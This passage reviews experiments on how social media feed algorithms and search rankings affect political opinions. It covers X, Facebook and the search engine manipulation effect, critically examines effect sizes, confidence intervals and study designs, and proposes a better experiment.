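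The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for an average of seven weeks between July and September, and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said afterwards that they had stayed on it always or most of the time. The analysis compares everyone by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stayed on it.

Random assignment produced four groups, two for each starting point. These are the raw results at the end:

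| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

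Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. People who switched put 4.7 percentage points more weight on issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, for instance as an attempt to stop his campaign, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. A combined index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction.

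Party identification and affective polarization did not change, with a combined estimate of −0.004 SD. This matches the null result of the Facebook experiment, whose main attitude measures also concerned polarization. Such measures can miss a shift that everyone shares. If Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale of conservatism, and a feed moves both groups three points to the right, the gap is still 40. A shared shift can't fully explain the Facebook result, though, because on X the shift appeared among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn, however, that their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

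The positive results come from only 1,206 of the 4,965 people, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and from 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. The true effects could be less than two points or nearly twice the published figures.

The table also shows that the results depend heavily on one group. The 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed stand apart on all three political measures, while the other three groups are close together. The researchers asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities only at the end, so they couldn't check whether those 626 had been more liberal on these questions from the start. Randomization makes a large imbalance unlikely, and adjusting for party, education and other traits measured beforehand made little difference. Chance alone would produce an effect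 this large on the combined index only about four times in 1,000. Still, repeating the experiment would be more useful than analyzing the same data again.

Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Among the 3,759 people who had started with it on, the two groups differed by 0.017 SD on the combined index, if anything in the conservative direction. The published significance level implies a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.05 SD either way, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

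Switching the algorithmic feed off probably doesn't just reverse the effect of switching it on. One significant and one insignificant result don't prove this by themselves, but if the effects were equal and opposite, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, nearly three times the standard error of the sum.

### What the algorithm added, and whom people followed

Gauthier and colleagues also examined what was in the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, regardless of which one they were using. A language model then labelled the posts.

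| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Conservative, from any account | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal, from any account | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The posts the algorithm picked averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for those in the chronological feed. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimated that the algorithm made conservative posts 19.9% more common and liberal posts 3.1% more common. It cut posts from news organizations by 58.1% and raised posts from political activists by 27.4%. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already prioritized right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his purchase may not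 be the cause of the tilt.

These figures are hard to explain simply by people seeing more conservative posts and coming to agree with them. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose views hardly changed, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents, whose views did change. Democrats may have discounted the extra posts, and there was little room for the other groups to see many more. For the people whose views shifted, the source of conservative content perhaps changed more than the amount, with activists replacing news organizations.

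The accounts people followed support this reading. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The algorithm had promoted activists on both sides, but only conservative activists gained followers. These percentages come from 556 people, so they represent roughly 32 people who switched and 23 who didn't.

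A further check used the chronological feeds that people assigned to the algorithmic feed were no longer using. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so it changes only when the user follows or unfollows accounts, or when those accounts post more or less often. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher, an increase of 28%. The two groups' feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

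This estimate is also imprecise, with a range of 2.6 to 15.5 points for conservative accounts. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison involves about 150 people.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off has no effect because it has already introduced people to activists, and the ones they chose to follow stay in their feeds. In an invented example, a woman follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow five activists who each post ten times a day. When she returns to a chronological feed, 50 of the 150 posts in it each day, or a third, come from activists she followed because of the algorithm.

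What people saw in their real feeds after switching off the algorithm is broadly consistent with this. They saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but conservative content overall did not change significantly. Nothing in the new feed would obviously have moved their opinions to the left.

But nobody in the experiment went from a chronological feed to the algorithm and back. The researchers combined results from one group that gained the algorithm and changed its opinions and another that lost the algorithm and didn't. We can therefore only infer that the first group would have kept its new opinions after returning to the chronological feed. Even if it had, the accounts people followed may not be the reason. Someone who has decided that the Trump investigations are unfair may still think so after she stops reading posts about them.

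The explanation is also incomplete for Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people in the Meta experiment kept seeing posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow. That is plausible, but nobody tested it in that experiment. The chronological Facebook feed also differed substantially from the algorithmic one, with two thirds more untrustworthy content and nearly 50% less incivility. Facebook feeds also contain many posts from friends and relatives, whom people rarely find through an algorithm.

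Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the two results are compatible for a different reason. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he attributes the shift to a system that amplifies the most engaging content, which on X in 2023 happened to be conservative. On another platform or in another country, the same kind of ranking might favour the left or neither side.

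### People who choose a chronological feed

The rival explanation is that the two halves of the X experiment involved different kinds of people. In 2023 users had to choose the chronological feed. Perhaps people who did so respond strongly when their feed changes, while people who accepted the default respond little to any feed.

The groups differed on several measured traits. Users of the chronological feed were a year and a half older on average, and more of them were white (82% against 77%) and college-educated (63% against 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for hard news.

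Gauthier and colleagues tested whether these differences could explain the result. They reweighted the people who had started on the chronological feed to match the characteristics of the algorithmic users, then reweighted the algorithmic users to match the chronological ones. The results held both times. They also used age, education and other characteristics to calculate how likely each person was to have chosen the chronological feed. People who resembled chronological users but hadn't chosen that feed did not respond as chronological users had. Both checks make it less likely that age, race, education or habits of use explain the result.

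Neither check accounts for unmeasured traits, as the researchers acknowledge. They mention a desire for control, which could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. The direction of the effect isn't obvious, since someone who values control might resist an algorithm's suggestions, or might pay closer attention to a feed and so learn more from it.

The raw percentages slightly support the follow explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had been using it all along: 42.5% against 43.3% on policy priorities, 25.2% against 23.4% on the Trump investigations, and 40.9% against 41.0% on Zelensky. A lasting effect that levels off would produce this match, which would be a coincidence if the two groups simply differ in how they respond to feeds. But it could be a coincidence, especially with 580 people and three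 related questions. The groups also differ in age and education, so they might not have ended up at the same level even if the algorithm affected them identically.

In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, Costa asks what years of exposure could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The match in the table suggests that years may not do much more than seven weeks. Many of the people who stayed on the algorithmic feed had presumably used it for far longer than that, and they were no more conservative on these questions than the newcomers.

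### Paying people to leave

Quitting a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. If those accounts sustain users' opinions, quitting should change political views even though switching off the algorithm doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues therefore regard experiments on quitting as support for their explanation.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran the first large deactivation experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They had a random group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Political polarization fell, and so did knowledge of the news. The fall was clearest for issue polarization, at 0.10 SD, about the size of the effects found on X. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

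A much larger version in 2020, again part of the Meta project, gave weaker results. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 for staying off for one week, so the groups differed only in the remaining five weeks.

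This time deactivation had no significant effect on either kind of polarization, and the researchers could rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD. They estimated that deactivating Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD, which was not significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, they cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978.

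The result closest to the one on X concerns votes. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 people switching from Trump to Biden. The effect narrowly missed the threshold the team had set in advance. There was no sign of this effect among people who left Instagram.

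Quitting reduced polarization in 2018 but not detectably in 2020, and it may have lost Trump a few votes. This only weakly supports the idea that the accounts people follow keep their opinions from changing. The 2018 polarization result also doesn't closely match the X experiment, where the algorithm affected views of current events but not affective polarization.

Quitting also changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of followed accounts. People who left Facebook in 2020 lost posts from their friends and groups as well as from activists. Their knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 standard deviations, though they may have become slightly better at recognizing false stories. They spent about ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, which have their own algorithms. The participants were also people willing to leave Facebook for money, and feeds may have more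 influence on other people.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would start with people who have no history on the platform. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the X experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would affect new users. New users have no old follow list and haven't yet settled on a feed, so studying them would avoid both problems that make the existing results hard to interpret.

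Researchers would first ask new users for their views on the relevant political questions and which feed they prefer, then randomly assign them a feed for three months regardless of preference. If the algorithm changed opinions only among people who wanted a chronological feed, unmeasured differences between users would explain the results on X. Those differences would not explain the results if other users' opinions changed just as much.

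In a second stage, the researchers would divide the people with algorithmic feeds into three groups. One would keep the algorithm. Another would switch to a chronological feed and keep all the accounts they had followed. The third would switch as well, but would also unfollow every account that the algorithm had introduced to them. Assuming the algorithm had shifted opinions in the first stage, the results would distinguish three possibilities:

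| What happens after switching off | Accounts kept | Accounts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts hold opinions in place | Shift remains | Shift fades |
| Opinions last without the accounts | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| Opinions depend on the current ranking | Shift fades | Shift fades |

The experiment would have to be several times larger than the one on X. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 SD, each group needs about 1,100 people. Detecting that half of that shift had faded takes about 4,400 per group. If about a quarter of participants again preferred a chronological feed, groups of 4,500 would also include enough of them to measure the first-stage effect on them separately. With a fourth group that stays on a chronological feed throughout, the total is 18,000 people who finish the study.

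Like other trials that randomize individuals, this one could miss effects on society as a whole, a weakness that *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also criticizes. But it could show whether an algorithm's effect on a person lasts after the algorithm is turned off. The platform would have to disclose every change to its ranking during the experiment, or the researchers would face the objection that Bagchi and colleagues raised about Facebook.

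## Does changing the order of posts or search results change what people think?

Switching an algorithm off changes many things about a feed at once, including how much anger its posts express, how much news it contains and whose posts appear. Researchers can isolate one of these by controlling the ranking themselves. Some only rerank, changing the order of items a platform has already selected, while others also hide or add items.

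### When Facebook hid emotional posts

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a notorious early experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, which tested whether people pick up emotions from what their friends write. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one random group of users and some negative posts from another. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each time a feed loaded, the software hid each post of the targeted kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

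Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, down 0.1 percentage points as a share of all their words, and more negative words, up 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so a fall of 0.1 points means about one fewer positive word every five weeks.

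Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' posts affect our moods, but they measured only what people wrote. Someone may write less cheerfully just to fit in with gloomy friends. Imitation might also fully explain why people wrote more positive words when their feeds showed fewer negative posts, because positive posts then made up a larger share of what they could imitate. The researchers argue that imitation can't be the full explanation for that result.

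The paper is better known for the dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its rules because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Inder Verma defended the journal's decision to publish in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, but worried that Facebook's practices were not fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal policy that sets those standards. The later experiments on live feeds described below used consenting volunteers.

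### Search results and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". They ran five experiments with a mock search engine. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used the search engine to learn more and were asked again whom they would vote for.

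In the first experiments, everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. A list biased towards candidate A began with the pages most favourable to A and ended with those most favourable to B. The control list alternated between them. The participants were Americans and the candidates were Australian politicians they barely knew. Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, a critique published by AlgorithmWatch, gives the votes from the first experiment, with 34 people in each group:

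| Order of results | Votes for A, before | Votes for A, after | Votes for B, before | Votes for B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best pages first | 8 | 22 | 26 | 12 |
| B's best pages first | 11 | 10 | 23 | 24 |
| Alternating | 17 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

The headline percentages come from a measure called vote manipulation power, or VMP:

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of people in the two biased groups who already preferred the candidate their list promoted, and $x'$ is the number who preferred that candidate afterwards. $x$ is 8 + 23 = 31 and $x'$ is 22 + 24 = 46, so the VMP is 15/31, or 48%. But the promoted candidates' net gain was only 15 of the 68 people in those groups, or 22%.

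Zweig objects that the measure adds together shifts towards both candidates, when a real manipulator would promote only one. The sum also doesn't show that A gained 14 votes from her list while B gained one from his. But combining the two groups has the advantage of roughly cancelling out any drift towards one candidate that occurs whatever order readers see the pages in, because that drift raises the count in one group and lowers it in the other.

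*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper that also uses the VMP, explains it better. If a group starts evenly split, the VMP equals the winning margin afterwards. With a VMP of 48%, the promoted candidate would rise from 50% to 74% and the other would fall to 26%, a margin of 48 points. Only 24% of voters would have changed their minds. Epstein and Robertson's conclusion describes the VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which doubles the true figure in a two-candidate race.

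The most realistic experiment took place in India just before a real election with three candidates. The candidate promoted in the search results gained 29 votes among 709 people in one group, 16 among 688 in another and 32 among 753 in the third, or between 2% and 4% of each group. Across the three groups, the number of people who supported the promoted candidate rose by 10.6%, a measure called "vote manipulation power" (VMP).

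The "20%" in the paper's summary is the VMP after Epstein and Robertson left out participants who turned against the candidate their list promoted, which raised it to 19.8%. They assumed that a search engine could learn to recognize such people and not show them the biased list. A figure of 80%, which Epstein has often quoted, comes from one of many demographic subgroups. Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough small subgroups will find a high number in one of them by chance.

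### From one session to an election

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest margin that a biased search engine could overturn as

$$W = i \times u \times \text{VMP}$$

where $i$ is the share of voters with internet access and $u$ is the share of those who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of them are undecided, the Indian VMP of 10.6% gives a margin of 0.85 percentage points. The adjusted figure of 19.8% gives 1.6 points, and the 48% from the first experiment gives 3.8. Some elections are that close, so the possibility deserves attention.

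Epstein (2016) went much further in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, writing that Google had already been determining the outcomes of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. His December 2023 testimony to the US Senate, *America's Digital Shield*, reprinted the 2015 paper as an appendix.

The experiments can't support that claim. They show what happens when every page favourable to one candidate appears above every page favourable to the other, but not that Google has ever ranked candidates this way. The formula also assumes that undecided voters look up the candidates, that the effect of one session lasts until polling day, and that advertising, friends and television don't counteract it. The Indian participants answered the questions again straight after searching, so even that study didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

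The laboratory effect seems solid. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a close replication, researchers have partly or fully reproduced it many times. The effect also extends beyond text. In the video paper, changing the order of YouTube videos about two Australian candidates produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 51.5%. Noticing the bias doesn't necessarily protect people. In the 2015 experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who recognized it shifted further than the rest, possibly because they had read the results more closely and so taken in more of the slanted material.

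In *The search engine manipulation effect*, a 2016 follow-up on the UK election, Epstein and Robertson attribute the effect partly to habit. They argue that people learn to trust whatever comes first because the top result in everyday searches is usually the best one. In a study by another team, *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), the bias of a list helped predict how far opinions moved only when people clicked through to the articles. The order seems to matter because it determines what people read, and glancing at a slanted list of headlines may have little effect.

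Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, gave 1,321 people sessions of three searches on debated topics and found that most of the change in attitudes came with the first search. Multiplying the effect of one search by the number of searches in a campaign would therefore overstate the total effect. People who already hold firm views also respond differently from undecided people. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), opinionated participants who saw biased rankings tended to read more results that opposed their views.

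### How a browser extension reorders a feed

A mock search engine is easy to build because it can show everyone the same pages. A convincing copy of someone's own feed is much harder to build because it depends on years of data about follows and clicks that only the platform has. Researchers instead alter the participant's real feed using a browser extension, a small program the participant installs that can change web pages before they appear.

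When the participant opens X, the site requests a batch of posts from X's servers. The extension intercepts the batch and sends it to the researchers' server, where a language model or a simpler classifier scores each post. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the page displays them as if X had ranked them that way. The control group's posts also go through the researchers' server but come back in their original order, so that both groups wait equally long.

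Researchers can use this method without the platform's permission, and the company can't easily adjust its ranking to make the results look better. But the method works only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media on their phones. It also changes what participants read without changing what everyone else reads or writes.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

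The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. One, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts that matched each participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Both lasted ten days, but the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days to measure what people normally saw. During those three days, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6% were hostile.

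| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so either experiment alone would be modest evidence, but together they are much stronger. If hostile posts had no effect, two independent experiments would both produce results this large in the predicted direction only about three times in 10,000. Most participants (74.2%) also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

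On average, the first treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day from what people saw and the second added about four, yet their effects on warmth were similar in size. Perhaps people react more to a few extra hostile posts than to the absence of many, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could be due to chance.

The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, which asked people to look back over the week. Warmth towards the other party still differed then, but only a day had passed, and Piccardi and colleagues did not follow people for longer. They found no significant effect on time spent on X, likes or reposts. They describe two degrees as equivalent to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the effect of changing a feed for a week may not last as a national trend does.

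### Five rankings on three platforms

In a much larger project, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside researchers could design feeds that improve relations between the parties. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Three of the five rankings came from a competition, and the team chose the other two.

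Several of the rankings draw on bridging-based ranking, an idea proposed by the technologist Aviv Ovadya. It promotes posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other, whereas ordinary engagement ranking promotes posts that delight one side and infuriate the other. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts, already uses bridging to select notes.

The table lists the five rankings and their effects compared with the platforms' own feeds. An asterisk marks an effect with a p-value below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 5% of the time.

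| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
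| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

The first two rankings differ only in their formula. Uprank Bridging scores a post by the average of six constructive qualities, $B$. The second ranking subtracts two penalties:

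$$S = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

$P$ covers scaremongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and $T$ covers insults, threats and other abuse. Suppose two posts about a school closure both score 0.5 for $B$ because they tell a moving personal story. The first scores 0.1 on each penalty, while the second scores 0.6 on each because it also calls the council traitors. Uprank Bridging ranks the posts equally, but with the penalties the first scores 0.4 and the second −0.1.

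**Polarization.** Stray and colleagues registered in advance a plan to compare all five rankings combined with the control group. In that comparison, polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combines a feeling thermometer with questions about being comfortable with friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. The 95% range runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so this change isn't significant by the usual standard, although the change in the index is. Roughly half the change in the index came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party.

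People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 11%), but 0.32 more on X (about 11%). The changes in minutes are small because participants averaged only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites on a computer. The researchers don't know why X differed. The result shows that an engagement-trained feed doesn't always keep people on a site longest.

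The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News didn't improve news knowledge. General trust in other people rose slightly. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts users hadn't chosen to follow, which may have crowded out posts they valued.

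### People who left and outcomes that didn't move

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, mainly by keeping it for a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers' plan had allowed for up to 12,000.

Such losses don't bias the comparison if similar people leave every group. Stray and colleagues found that treated and control participants answered surveys at almost identical rates, and that traits such as gender, party and initial polarization did not predict which group would lose someone. They also compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes any fixed difference between the people who stayed. The treatment could still have driven away people whose views were changing in a particular direction. Because the effect is so small, a few such departures could produce it. If 27 people in every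 1,000 became more polarized by a full SD, and all of them quit the treated group but stayed in the control group, the treated group would appear 0.027 SD less polarized.

Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes. If the rankings affected none of them, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by ten and accept only p-values below 0.005. The published estimate for polarization implies a p-value of about 0.02, so it doesn't meet this threshold. The findings of worse user experience and extra time on X do.

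That correction is probably too strict here, because the designers said beforehand that four of the five rankings targeted polarization, so it wasn't picked out of ten outcomes afterwards. All five estimates are also in the direction of less polarization, but they share a control group, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The evidence favours a real but very small effect. It is too weak to show which ranking works best, and the researchers say they can't distinguish the rankings statistically.

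*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray's account of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. It would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt their writing to the new ranking. The first would increase the effect simply by increasing exposure to the ranking. The other two depend on a feedback loop in which ranking changes what people write and share, which then changes what there is to rank. Researchers have yet to demonstrate that full loop on a live platform.

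### Feeds that seem insightful but mislead

A feed might affect more than warmth between parties. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested whether ranking affects how accurate people's beliefs are and how much they agree with each other. They published the full version at a computing conference in 2026.

First, 497 Americans voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was). Then 995 new participants gave their view on each topic from 0 to 100, read a feed of just three posts about it, and gave their view again. The researchers assigned each person to one of five rankings:

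- **Random** showed any three posts.
- **Engagement** showed the posts with the most votes of either kind.
- **Personalized engagement** showed liberals the posts that liberals had voted up most, and did the same for conservatives.
- **Bridging** showed the posts whose upvotes were most evenly divided between liberals and conservatives.
- **"Intelligence-based"** ranking favoured posts that the other side had voted up and the reader's own side had passed over, in the hope of exposing people to inconvenient facts.

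Personalized engagement, the ranking most like a commercial feed, came last for both agreement and accuracy. Yet its posts got more upvotes and were rated more insightful than posts under any other ranking. This casts some doubt on the view that feeds serve people well by giving them what they like. Asking users whether a feed is informative may also be a poor way to find out whether it is.

The alternatives did less well than the publicity implies. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton saying that the intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based ranking. That is true of personalized engagement ranking, but plain engagement ranking beat the intelligence-based ranking on collective accuracy in 83% of comparisons. Bridging produced more agreement than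 personalized engagement in 65% of comparisons, but random posts produced more agreement than bridging in 65%. One reason may be that this version of bridging rewards balance between the two sides and ignores the total number of upvotes, so a post with two upvotes from each side outranks one with 100 from liberals and 90 from conservatives.

These percentages are also less certain than they look. Each ranking had about 200 participants, and the researchers compared the rankings by drawing 10,000 overlapping groups of 100 from those same people. They recognized that ordinary significance tests would be meaningless on such data, so they counted a hypothesis as partly supported if the favoured ranking beat any one of its four rivals more than 51% of the time. If all five rankings worked equally well, a given ranking would still beat at least one rival about four times in five, so "partial support"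 for bridging and for intelligence-based ranking is close to no evidence. The result for personalized engagement is more interesting, though it still needs repeating. It came last on both agreement and accuracy, which would happen to any particular ranking by luck about one time in 25.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that the effects varied greatly by topic, and quotes Lorenz-Spreen calling the algorithms "highly simplified". Bridging has a further drawback on real platforms. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied it to 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version raised the quality of the sites at the top, but it could also push down links about controversial subjects. Hardly any links about abortion please both sides, so a feed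 that ranks all topics together may rank them below links about less divisive topics.

### The effects side by side

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | People and length | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Hid positive posts | Part of a sample of 689,003, one week | Positive words in users' own posts | −0.1 percentage points (0.02 SD) |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | Reordered search results | 2,150, one session | Votes for the promoted candidate | +2 to 4 percentage points |
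| Piccardi and colleagues | Moved hostile posts down | 727, seven days | Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Added hostile posts | 529, seven days | Warmth towards the other party | −2.5 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386, up to six months | Gap in warmth between the parties | −1.5 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 9,386, up to six months | Polarization index | −0.027 SD |

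The table leaves out Burton and colleagues because their published effect sizes describe differences between groups of 100 people. Averages of 100 people vary far less than individuals do, so a small change in each person counts as a "medium" or "large" effect on that scale.

The two thermometer results measure different things, although Stray and colleagues present them as similar. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the parties. If half of that change came from cooler feelings towards people's own side, as in the index, then warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of what Piccardi and colleagues found. The search finding is different again because it concerns a choice between candidates in a survey, and people may switch candidates after a much smaller change of opinion than the switch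 suggests. A voter who is almost indifferent can switch after reading one good article.

### Why moving hostile posts can do more than date order

Switching Facebook and Instagram to chronological order in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarization, and neither did switching X's algorithm on or off in 2023. The simplest explanation is that sorting by date removes little hostile content. On Facebook, it removed fewer than two uncivil posts from every 100 and added political and untrustworthy ones, which may have increased polarization. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten hostile posts from every 100 and left most of the feed unchanged. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the gap between these figures is large.

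A chronological feed also keeps every hostile post from the accounts a user follows, including accounts the algorithm introduced them to, as Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) points out. Reranking by content moves hostile posts lower in the feed, whoever wrote them.

The five rankings give this explanation some support. Moving constructive posts up had a significant effect on polarization only when hostile posts were also moved down. But the difference between those two rankings could be due to chance, and Add News worked just as well without removing any hostile posts. Hostility may be one of several things in a feed that affect how people feel about the other party.

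Part of the contrast also comes from how researchers label their results. The effect of 0.027 SD in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge counts as positive, without a correction for the number of outcomes. The slightly larger estimate of 0.031 SD for people who left Facebook in 2020 counted as a null result after such a correction. Only the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues found a clearly larger effect, about 0.08 SD if we assume that warmth towards the other party has an SD of 25 degrees. Its participants had unusually political feeds because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed had less than 5% political content. The participants also answered the final survey just one day after the treatment ended.

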